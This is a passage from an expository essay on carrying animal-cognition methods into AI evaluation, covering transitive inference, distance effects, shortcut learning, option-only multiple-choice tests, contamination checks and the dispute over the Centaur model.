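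The monkeys that memorised could also match. When the researchers gave them counterbalanced problems, they readily switched to matching and became as accurate as the others. A failed control therefore showed which route a monkey was using, but not that it lacked the intended ability.

Pigeons can also change how they solve a task. In 2008, Bodily, Katz and Wright trained pigeons to match pictures, increasing the number of pictures while keeping the procedure the same. According to Rane and colleagues, the birds memorised answers when the set was small, at 24 pictures for example, and learned a general rule as it grew to 768. Testing the birds on new pictures shows which method they used, because memorised answers don't help with those. As with the twenty-digit sums, a larger set makes memorising harder but doesn't change the rule.

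A large set is not always necessary, however. *Concept Learning and Learning Strategies* (1997) reports an experiment in which pigeons trained with only three pictures. Before choosing, each bird had to respond to the sample 0, 1, 10 or 20 times, depending on its group. Birds that had to respond more times learned less about whole displays and more about the relation between sample and choice. The 20-response group matched new pictures as accurately as familiar ones. Presumably the extra responses made the birds attend to the sample.

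The new pictures also have to be new to the animal. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, a review, describes pigeons that learned to match red and green and then did reasonably well with yellow and blue. This didn't show that they had learned a general rule, because pigeons see yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the new problems were close to the old ones.

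Such results make it hard to say which species can learn an abstract concept. Katz, Wright and Bodily argue in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* that the answer depends on the strategy the animals use and on the details of the test. A tester who used only 24 pictures might conclude that pigeons cannot learn to match, but would conclude that they can after using 768.

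### Excluding one explanation after another

In the matching experiments, leaving out the sample was enough to expose the shortcut. Number is harder to isolate, because a display with more dots usually differs in other ways too. A monkey that tells the six faces of a die apart may be counting spots, or it may only be comparing how much black each face contains.

Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace dealt with this problem in a 2000 study of macaques. They changed the sizes of the dots so that a monkey could no longer succeed by using the total dark area. But if five dots cover the same area as two, each of the five must be smaller, so a monkey could instead use the size of a single dot. The researchers then varied the sizes almost at random to remove that clue. Rane and colleagues count seven sets of displays in all, each meant to rule out a different way of succeeding without using number.

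A monkey could have a separate trick for each of the seven, as some of Bruner's monkeys had a separate answer for each of 200 displays. This is unlikely if the monkey also passes on displays it has never seen. An unlisted route remains possible, as in the calculation with Bayes' rule, but it becomes less likely as researchers look for one and fail to find it.

A dispute about human infants shows how long the search can last. Melanie Mitchell describes it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2007 J. K. Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a short puppet play in which a wooden circle with googly eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up from below, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper. The researchers took this as evidence that infants as young as six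 months judge others by how they behave. They had run control experiments to check, for example, that the infants did not simply prefer upward movement.

In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top of the hill but not in the other scene, a difference those controls had not covered. They made new versions in which the circle bounced at the top, at the bottom or in both places. The infants tended to prefer whichever puppet appeared in the scene with the bounce, and they split evenly when both scenes had one.

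Hamlin replied in 2015 with further experiments suggesting that small differences in Scarf's puppet scenes had kept the infants from seeing that the circle was trying to climb, so they had no help or hindrance to judge. The objection was fair, because a control condition is only informative if it leaves the intended route open. If Hamlin was right, Scarf's scenes had blocked that route as well as the unintended one, which von Osten's small blinders had failed to block in his horse's case.

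Researchers had argued for seventeen years about why infants preferred the helper. In 2024, a group of 37 laboratories ran the largest test, repeating the original study with many more infants, and found no significant preference. Infants may still notice kindness, since reaching for a puppet may be a poor measure of what they notice. But the result removes much of the evidence that both sides were trying to explain. A large replication in 2008 might have made the later control experiments unnecessary.

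### Morgan's Canon and its critics

When faced with such disputes, many researchers have followed Morgan's Canon, the rule that favours explaining an animal's behaviour by lower mental faculties rather than higher ones. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published it in 1894 and later added that it does not apply if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

In practice the lower explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal comes to connect events that occur together, as Pavlov's dogs connected a sound with food. Researchers often treat this as the "null hypothesis", which stands until someone disproves it. *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, objects that the statistical term makes this default seem better justified than it is. A statistical null hypothesis attributes a difference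 in the data to sources of variation other than the one being tested, and the design of the experiment gives a reason to start there. But associative learning is a substantial claim about how an animal's mind works, so anyone who prefers it needs a reason, such as better predictions or evidence from other experiments.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that the Canon guards against crediting an animal with an ability it lacks, but not against denying it an ability it has. Nothing in logic makes the second error less serious. Sober also points out that simplicity can favour the higher explanation. If people and chimpanzees do the same thing, and people do it by reasoning, it may be simpler to suppose that both inherited the ability from a common ancestor than that each species evolved its own mechanism. This argument is strongest for close relatives and doesn't support claims about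 language models, which share no ancestor with us.

Simon Fitzpatrick, another philosopher, would drop the Canon altogether. He thinks researchers should accept whichever explanation the evidence favours, whether high or low, and suspend judgement when it favours neither.

Bruner's 21 monkeys support his view. Memory could explain all the good scores until the trials without a sample, which showed that eleven monkeys were memorising and ten were matching. Anyone applying the Canon before those trials would have classed every monkey as a memoriser and been wrong about ten, while anyone generously assuming that all were matching would have been wrong about eleven. It is also unclear which explanation is simpler, since a single rule replaces 40 separate memories.

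The Canon is still useful as advice about what to test next. Pfungst looked for a signal because he thought Hans might be doing something easier than arithmetic. The Canon is misused when a researcher thinks of a lower explanation and treats it as established without running the experiment.

Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who has written about both animal and artificial minds, argues that critics often compare animals with an inflated picture of human thought. He calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", a blend of anthropocentrism and confabulation. For example, when a chimpanzee seems to know what a rival can see, a sceptic may reply that it is only reacting to the direction of the rival's gaze. But people also rely on gaze and posture to judge what others know, and they rarely reason it out from first principles. The sceptic's objection would therefore also rule out much of everyday human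 mind-reading.

Morgan's Canon does not protect against this, because it limits claims about animals but not about people. Buckner recommends adding a principle from David Hume, who held that when people and animals do the same thing, an explanation offered for one should be tried on the other. An experimenter following this principle would give people the same control condition as the animal or AI model, without assuming that the people will pass.

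## Patterns of error in animals and models

Wrong answers often reveal more about the method used than right answers do. A pupil who writes 52 − 38 = 26 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The same method gives the correct answer to 58 − 32, so the pupil could get full marks on a test in which no sum requires borrowing.

The psychologist Alex Taylor argues in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* (2015) that researchers comparing animal minds have relied too much on tests of this sort. He says that for over a century they mostly recorded whether an animal could solve a problem, which led to much debate and little progress. Taylor, Bastos and two colleagues later developed an alternative in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (2022). Because several different mental processes can produce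 the same behaviour, they recommend looking for signatures, which are the errors, biases and limits that one process would produce and its rivals would not. They recommend this for machines as well as animals.

Signature testing works only if the rival explanations are precise enough to predict different mistakes. Psychologists have spent decades trying to make explanations of transitive inference that precise. Transitive inference is the step from "A beats B" and "B beats C" to "A beats C".

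### Choosing B over D

Suppose an experimenter rewards a pigeon for choosing symbol A over B, and B over C. When A and C appear together for the first time, the pigeon picks A. It need not have inferred anything, because choosing A has always been rewarded and choosing C never has.

Adding two more symbols rules out that explanation. The experimenter trains the animal on four pairs (A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E) and then offers B and D together. In training, B is right against C but wrong against A, and D is right against E but wrong against C, so each has been right in half of its trials. Rats, pigeons and monkeys still reliably choose B. In *Transitive inference in animals*, the philosopher Colin Allen, one of Taylor's co-authors, quotes two neuroscientists who called this "unambiguous evidence for transitive inference". He disagrees, because an animal could make the same choice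 by learning how rewarding each symbol is.

One reason is that B ends up being rewarded at a higher rate than D, although the design treats them equally. An animal soon learns to avoid B when A is present, since choosing A is always rewarded. It makes more mistakes between C and D, since choosing C is rewarded only some of the time. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* describes this explanation. In a made-up example, an animal sees each pair 100 times and errs 10 times on each of the two end pairs and 30 times on each of the two middle ones. It has then chosen B 80 times for 70 rewards (88%) and D 120 times for 90 rewards (75%). If it prefers whichever symbol has been rewarded at a higher rate, it will choose B over D.

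Value could also transfer from one symbol to another. Zentall and Sherburne trained pigeons on two separate pairs of symbols, A with B and C with D. They rewarded the birds every time for choosing A, only half the time for choosing C, and never for choosing B or D. When the experimenters then offered B and D together, the pigeons tended to choose B, which had appeared beside the more reliably rewarded symbol. The training did not rank B above D, so the birds cannot have inferred this preference from an order.

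On the rival account, the animal combines the four pairs into a mental line running from A to E and compares positions on it. It can order any two items this way, and it could use the line in other tasks too.

### Where the evidence separates the two accounts

If an animal remembers the items as positions on a mental line, it should confuse neighbouring items more often than distant ones, and so do better on B against F than on B against C. Psychologists call this the symbolic distance effect, and they have found it in people, pigeons and monkeys.

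Learned values can produce the same effect. A learner could give each item one number and adjust the numbers until the better item in every training pair leads by 1. The smallest numbers that do this are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for A to E. The learner has never seen B with D, but B leads D by 2, twice the gap between neighbours, so random noise is less likely to reverse the choice. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization* shows that models which add up separate contributions from each item encode transitive relations automatically. Allen also describes a simple neural network, built by De Lillo and colleagues, that chose B over D and reproduced the distance effect.

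Researchers learn more from tests in which reward history and list order favour different choices. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) gave monkeys and people a block of trials with only the last two items of a seven-item list, F and G. F therefore built up a long record of reward before training on the other items began. An animal that relied on that record should have kept choosing F over items ranked above it. The monkeys, who had learned many such lists, came to expect that a new item would beat F. The people, who were new to the task, favoured F at first but soon stopped.

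Monkeys can also carry an order from one task to another. In *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, Jensen, Altschul and colleagues (2013) gave monkeys two tasks. In one, the monkeys were rewarded only after touching all the items on a screen in the right order, and in the other they chose between two items. Monkeys that had learned a list in either task did better from the start of the other. This is hard to explain if they had learned only a separate reward value for each choice.

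Results from other species are mixed. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* reports that all four hens chose correctly between B and E, but only two did between B and D. For three of the hens, the choices did not depend on how often each item had been rewarded. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* found that bees, by contrast, rely on the associative strength of each odour.

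If the two routes use different parts of the brain, brain damage might show which one an animal relies on. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, could still learn the separate pairs but had trouble choosing B over D. Researchers at Drake University found that such damage impaired only the pigeons that had not relied on reward values. An average over all the birds would have hidden the difference between the two groups, as ordinary scores did with Bruner's monkeys.

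A drug experiment on people suggests the opposite. Frank, O'Reilly and Curran (2008), in *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference*, report that a sedative thought to disrupt the hippocampus badly impaired people's recall but improved their transitive choices. They infer that simple reward learning elsewhere in the brain is enough to pick B. The experiment had only 11 people per drug, and the inference depends on how the sedative affects the brain. Greene (2007), in *Implicit transitive inference and the human hippocampus*, had already objected that nobody had shown that the sedative switches off the hippocampus, that its effects on other regions do not matter, or that it spares unconscious memory.

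Allen suspects that animals use both routes. A longer list helps to tell them apart, because in a seven-item list C and E have neighbours with equal reward records. Reward learning could still favour C if A passes some of its value to B, and B passes some to C. Each extra item makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

### The same problem given to a language model

*Position*, the paper by Rane and colleagues on animal cognition and model evaluation, includes a transitive-inference experiment on one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). In the easiest version, the researchers stated a few relations and asked how A compared with C, or B with D. They then gave the model six statements linking seven items and asked about every possible pair. The items were animals listed from largest to smallest, animals in the reverse of their true order, or random eight-character strings. They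 wrote the relation as "bigger" in some prompts and as ">" in others, which should make no difference to someone reasoning from the statements.

Their last version copied the animal experiments. They gave the model neighbouring pairs from a list of seven unrelated words, had it choose one word from each pair, and told it after each choice whether it was correct. GPT-4o learned the six pairs within three to five trials each, and the researchers continued to ten. They then tested it on new pairs from the middle of the list, such as B and F, and repeated the procedure ten times with different pairings.

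| Task | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple questions about A and C, or B and D | 100% |
| Seven animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Seven words learned by trial and error | 40%, roughly chance |

The experiment illustrates five principles that Rane and colleagues take from animal research:

- Experimenters should try to break their own explanation, as the researchers did by swapping "bigger" for ">".
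- They should vary the materials. With the true order alone, they would have missed the fall to 78%.
- They should study the kinds of failure. GPT-4o did worst on stated pairs from the middle of the list, a pattern also found in people and animals.
- They should keep behaviour apart from mechanism. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, and biologists call this "functional" teaching because they do not know whether the adults have any idea of what a pup knows. An evaluator could similarly credit a model with functional transitive inference.
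- They should give the test-taker a fair chance. The researchers explained the word task to GPT-4o in advance, which no pigeon could have understood.

The experimenters conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that its success depends on how the problem is presented. In the word task, no term such as "bigger" indicated that the words had an order, and the experimenters could later have rewarded G over A without contradicting any earlier trial. Rats and pigeons do generalise from such training, but perhaps only because some items have been rewarded more than others. A model that fails to do the same may lack a habit of generalising rather than an ability to reason.

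Experiments on small networks support this reading. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to compare neighbouring images in a ranking. When the ranking stayed the same throughout training, the networks stored it in their weights (their adjustable numbers) and correctly compared images they had never seen together. When each prompt gave a new ranking, the networks learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer, which worked for every training question but failed on new pairs from the middle of the list. Networks of the same design did learn to infer from the prompt once the training questions included distant pairs, but they showed no distance effect, so the absence of such a signature does not prove that a network lacks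 the ability.

### A distance effect that runs backwards

GPT-4o also showed the usual distance effect with all three sets of items and both ways of writing the relation. This is surprising if it was reasoning through the statements one by one, because distant pairs take more steps and should be harder. Getting from B to D requires combining two statements, while getting from B to H requires combining six. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 90% of the time for B to D and 74% for B to H. A mental line or learned values should instead make distant pairs easier.

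Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found both patterns in the same people. Forty volunteers learned from feedback which of two pictures some aliens preferred. The two pictures were always neighbours in a ranking of seven. When tested on those pictures with the clues hidden, the volunteers were more accurate on distant pairs. With new pictures and visible clues, they were less accurate and much slower on distant pairs.

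The researchers also tested 22 openly available language models. The models generally did better on distant pairs when they compared the populations of real countries without a list to consult, but they did worse on distant pairs when they were given an invented ranking of people by height. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, 15 showed both patterns. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, 18 of 19 used more tokens on distant pairs in the invented rankings.

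The end items of the list may explain the contrast with GPT-4o. The first item never loses and the last never wins, so a test-taker can get any pair containing one of them right without combining statements, as the copying networks of Geerts and colleagues did. In a seven-item list, every pair five or six places apart contains an end item. Rane and colleagues tested these pairs, which would make distant pairs look easy, whereas Russin and colleagues built lists of eleven items and analysed only the middle seven. Differences between the models or prompts could also explain the disagreement, and nobody has yet run both designs on one model.

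Unlike animal researchers, Russin and colleagues could make very selective lesions. When they erased the part of Qwen3-32B's internal activity that encoded an item's rank, the model got worse at comparing familiar items but not at reasoning from a list. Disabling 32 of the 4,096 components that carry information from one part of the text to another had the reverse effect. The lesion results and the opposite distance effects together are much stronger evidence for two routes than either is alone. The evidence for animals is incomplete, because no species other than humans is known to have shown the backwards effect.

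### Errors that follow the probability of the answer

People and models share the two distance effects, but other errors seemed at first to be unique to models. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a network trained to predict text would tend to produce probable text even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The same rule decodes both kinds of sentence, so a person who applied it letter by letter would do about equally well on each.

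That result is out of date as a measure of ability, but the pattern appeared again a year later, when the same group tested o1, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. It was far more accurate on many of the tasks, but it still did better, and used fewer tokens, when the right answer was probable text.

Russin and colleagues found a related effect of prior knowledge in their 22 models. They listed real countries or animals in the wrong order and told the models to answer only from the list. Without written reasoning, the models did worse on the reversed lists than on true ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. Accuracy on the reversed lists improved with more reasoning in 98 of the 110.

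People make this mistake too. In a second experiment, 99 volunteers read statements about the weights of nine animals, and those whose statements contradicted the real order were less accurate. Being misled by prior beliefs is therefore weak evidence of a non-human route. McCoy's cipher provides better evidence, because a fixed rule leaves less room for belief. However, a person who guesses words from a few decoded letters would also find likely sentences easier.

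Accuracy stops being informative once a model gets nearly everything right, even if its method has not changed. Evaluators then have to make the problems harder or measure something else, such as the number of tokens the model needs.

### Whether hard questions are hard for both

An evaluator can also compare people and models one question at a time. Lexin Zhou and colleagues did this in a 2024 paper in *Nature* and found that questions people consider difficult tend to be difficult for language models as well. But the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. An evaluator can usually trust a person who has solved a hard equation to solve an easy one, but could not safely assume the same of the models they tested.

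In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) describe image-recognition networks that match or beat people on ordinary photographs but fail when someone alters the photographs in ways that people cannot see. They take this as a sign that the networks rely on textures and other surface patterns. Language models have trouble with sums such as 100100100 + 999999. Their tokens can hold several digits, so they receive a long number in chunks, and they do much better when researchers reduce this problem. The errors are therefore stronger evidence that models read numbers in an unfamiliar way than that they cannot add.

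Animal researchers have made the corresponding mistake. When dogs failed to find a treat that someone had carried behind a screen in a container, researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work suggested that the dogs had been following the container rather than the treat.

Psychologists have a formal way to ask whether a question works alike in two groups. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of each answer, whichever group they belong to:

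P(correct answer | ability, group) = P(correct answer | ability)

Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they often match test-takers by total score. In a hypothetical arithmetic test of 40 questions, an evaluator compares the pupils and models that got 30 right. On one question, 80% of these pupils succeed but only 40% of these models. The odds of success are 4 to 1 for the pupils and 2 to 3 for the models, a sixfold difference. Psychologists call such a difference between groups matched on overall score differential item functioning. The evaluator would then look for the cause, which might be the length of the numbers.

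Test designers developed these checks to compare groups of people, such as speakers of different languages. *AI Evaluation* (2014) pointed out that a century of research on how test questions relate to abilities had used only humans, so a question might measure something else in a machine.

The checks are difficult to apply to AI because they need many test-takers, and fifty models that share designs and training text may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent ones. The checks also match test-takers by total score, which assumes that most of the test measures the same thing in both groups. If every question tests skill in pupils and memory in models, the checks may not flag any of them. Even if a test passes, pupils and models may be using different routes that make the same questions hard.

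### Why shared errors may mean little

*CogArena* (2026), a set of ten behavioural experiments for AI agents, scores 39 signatures and divides them into capacities and biases. A capacity is a pattern that people show and that the best strategy also produces, so any agent that performs well will show it, whatever route it uses. A bias is a pattern in which people depart from the best strategy or express a preference that no strategy requires, so a capable agent may reasonably differ. A bias shared with people therefore looks like better evidence of a shared process than a shared capacity does.

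A language model, however, could reproduce a human bias because it has learned what people write, without going through the process that causes the bias in people. Its training text contains people's mistakes, as well as textbooks and articles that describe psychologists' favourite problems with the usual wrong answers. An evaluator can make this explanation less likely by inventing new problems, as Russin and colleagues did with their rankings by height, or by looking for patterns that people seldom write about, such as the effect of distance on the amount of reasoning needed.

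A model can make humanlike errors without copying people or using a humanlike process. Geerts and colleagues trained their small networks on images of handwritten characters and the order between them, with no human answers to imitate. The networks still did better on pairs that were further apart in the order and on pairs that included an end item. People, pigeons and these networks may share the distance effect simply because any learner that stores a noisy position for each item will confuse neighbours.

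## Experiments that alter the test given to a model

An evaluator who suspects that a model relies on a particular shortcut can change the test and see how the score changes. Pfungst did this when he hid the questioner from the horse. The method is easier to use on a language model because an evaluator can restart the model before every trial, so it cannot tire or learn from one control trial how to pass the next.

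### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to tell stars from moons by position rather than shape.

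At least three rules fitted the training pictures: the network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would use shape, but nothing in the training pictures made it a better rule than the other two. Developers usually test a model on examples drawn at random from the same collection as its training data, and a network using any of the three rules would pass such a test. Geirhos and colleagues call position and pixel counting shortcuts because they fail once the shapes move or change size.

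*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a high-scoring image classifier trained on a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in the corner naming their source, and the classifier relied on it. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier could no longer recognise the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network they trained on the same collection also scored highly but did not rely on the tag.

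The other study concerned language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For instance, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could answer this example correctly by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported that rule and 261 contradicted it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote thousands of new pairs, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".

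The four models were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. A model that merely lacked the ability would have guessed. A model needs some misleading rule to be wrong this consistently, so a score near zero is much stronger evidence of such a rule than a score near 50% would be.

### Answering without the question

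The simplest alteration is to leave out something that the intended route requires, as Bruner did with the sample picture. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer choices from three benchmarks without the questions. All 12 scored well above chance. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a school science test on which random guessing gives about 25%.

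Newer models can often pick the right answer from the options alone, even on a test filtered to prevent this. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions from an examination for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, only the options for each question, eight times in random orders, and discarded the questions it got right five or more times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku 4.5 scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 52% on the same questions from the options alone, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49%.

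A score above 25% does not always mean that a model has used the options. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, picked option A 92% of the time and scored 29%, because A was the right answer to 29% of the questions. To remove this effect, Ovcharov took 400 of the questions and put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. Suppose that a model ignores the content and picks the four positions with probabilities *q*A, *q*B, *q*C and *q*D. Its accuracy when the right answer is at A is then *q*A, and so on, which gives

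accuracy at A + accuracy at B + accuracy at C + accuracy at D = *q*A + *q*B + *q*C + *q*D = 1

A model that ignores the content of the options would average 25%, however strongly it prefers one position. GPT-5.6's four accuracies averaged 50%, so it was using the content of the options.

One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions" and one of the wrong ones is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the first phrase as real law without reading the question. This route is unintended, but it uses some of the knowledge that the examination is supposed to test. It is not available on LEXam, another set of law questions, where the options are phrases such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question. The same experiment gave scores at chance on LEXam.

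GPT-5.6 got 96% right on a sample of the Ukrainian questions when it could read them. The fall to about 52% without them shows that it normally uses the question for many items, though it may still take an unintended route on the others. If a score did not fall, the test would give no evidence that the model had used the question. The model might still be able to use it, just as Bruner's monkeys turned out to be able to match even though they had been memorising.

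### Checking for memorised answers

The Ukrainian questions and answers have been public since July 2024, so newer models may have trained on them. Ovcharov checked for this by hiding one of the wrong options and asking a model to reproduce it. The examiners invented the wrong options, so a model that knew only the law could not work out their wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 6.4%.

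Both models had therefore probably seen some of the material. But when they saw only the options, they did no better on the questions whose hidden option they could reproduce than on the others. This makes memory unlikely to be the main explanation, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Ovcharov also tested GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly ends before the questions appeared. It scored close to chance when it saw only the options, but that may be because it is a weaker model.

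A model may also work out the missing question. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, models wrote out a guess at the question and then answered it. On ARC, the guess matched the original question in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested this more directly on medical examinations by asking models to reconstruct each question from its four options, and the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of the questions. This does not prove that they answer by reconstructing the question, since an easy question may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

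*BenchMarker* (2026), a set of tools for finding faulty questions, reports a shortcut only if a model picks the right option without seeing the question and also fails to reconstruct it. This avoids penalising a model for a reasonable inference from the options. However, a model that has memorised the whole item can also reproduce its question, so evaluators would have to check for contamination separately.

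Ovcharov's results also show that after designers discard the questions one model can guess, a stronger model can still guess many of the rest. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a researcher's blog post, describes a related problem that arises even without shortcuts. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly and the designers keep only the 30% it got wrong, it scores zero on the finished benchmark. A second model that is no better, but whose errors are independent of the first model's, would score 70%, so the benchmark would appear to show rapid progress when there had been none.

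### Answering without the picture

Evaluators have found the same problem in tests of vision. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them and calls the result a "mirage-score". The score was above one half for every model on every benchmark, so each model kept more than half of its accuracy when the images were removed. Some models described an image that they had not been given and reasoned from the description.

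The mirage-score does not correct for guessing. On a four-option test, a model that scored 50% with the images and 25% without them would have a mirage-score of 0.5, even if it had only guessed when the images were missing. Evaluators should therefore also compare the model's accuracy without images to chance.

In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) examined six video benchmarks and found accuracy significantly above chance without the video. They add that this result alone does not show whether a model used memory, clues in the answer options or general knowledge of what usually happens in videos.

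### The Centaur model without its instructions

Experiments that withhold information are also central to a dispute in psychology. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychological experiments. They trained it on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each record contains the instructions, what the participant saw and the choices they made, and Centaur predicts the next one. It predicted new participants' choices better than models psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

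Because people tend to repeat or alternate their choices, critics suspected that Centaur might be predicting each choice from the earlier ones without using the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could still beat the specialised models with the task removed from the prompt. With the earlier choices removed instead, it did worse than the specialised models on some tasks.

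Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. It still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions, and on two when they gave it only the list of choices. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J, Centaur largely did not follow it and again beat the specialised models on all four. They conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions.

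The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. With its instructions removed, one task still contained lines such as "You would have gotten 50 points, had you accepted to plant the tree", from which a person could work out much of the task. The order to choose J is also a strange test, because Centaur is meant to predict what participants did, and the record showed that they had not obeyed the order. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original instructions in every task, so it must have used them to some extent.

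Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data as Centaur. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained when they removed information:

retention = (error from guessing − error with the altered text) ÷ (error from guessing − error with the full text)

A retention of 1 means the change did no harm, and 0 means the model predicted no better than guessing. The results are averages over 27 experiments.

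| Text given to the models | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full record | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Details of what participants saw and were told replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Little more than the earlier choices | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced the models' performance only slightly, but removing the details of the trials eliminated almost all of it. The models therefore could not perform well from earlier choices alone in most experiments. They could in the two tasks on which Xie and Zhu had reported the shortcut, so both findings can be right about different tasks.

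The models probably got negative retention figures because they had never trained on texts with the details blanked out and made confident mistakes. A model that simply lacked information could guess evenly and get a retention of 0. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much the models depend on those details.

Even if Centaur used the details of a task, that would not make it a model of how people think. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Oh and Gobet make the more modest claim that their own models indicate how predictable people's choices are in a given experiment. Psychologists could then see how much their theories could improve.

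### Predicting the answers from single words

A second kind of experiment tests the benchmark before testing any model. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) asked whether a program far too simple to have the intended ability could still predict the right answers. For each of 19 benchmarks, on subjects such as law, causation and spatial reasoning, they trained simple statistical classifiers on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. The classifiers used features such as which words and pairs of adjacent words appeared.

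The benchmarks had different numbers of options, so the researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) ÷ (1 − chance accuracy)

With two equally likely answers, guessing is right 50% of the time, so an accuracy of 60% gives a kappa of 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. The best classifiers exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. On two of them, which tested corporate lobbying and spatial reasoning, kappa was above 0.6, which would correspond to more than 80% accuracy in the two-answer case.

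A high kappa shows that a system could do well on the benchmark without the intended ability, but not that any language model does so. To test whether language models do, the researchers compared the scores of 44 of them on the questions the classifiers got right and the questions the classifiers got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the questions the classifiers got right, but the statistical evidence was only moderate. Those questions might also have been easier, in which case a model with the intended ability would show the same difference.

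Geirhos and colleagues recommend a version of Morgan's Canon for machine learning, but the high kappas on nine benchmarks show only where to look for a shortcut. The other ten benchmarks have low kappas but may still contain cues more complicated than pairs of words.

To find out whether a model uses such a cue, an evaluator has to change which answer the cue accompanies. If the word "not" usually accompanies the answer "false", the evaluator can write new questions in which it accompanies "true". New questions also help to distinguish reliance on the cue from memorisation. A model that relies on "not" will do well on unpublished questions that keep the old pattern and badly on those that reverse it, while a model that has memorised the benchmark will have no advantage on either.

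### Changing the item but keeping the task

A third kind of experiment removes a suspected cue but keeps everything the intended route needs. In one example from Balepur and colleagues, a question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options, chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer from the options alone, though anyone who read the question and knew the chemistry could still answer it.

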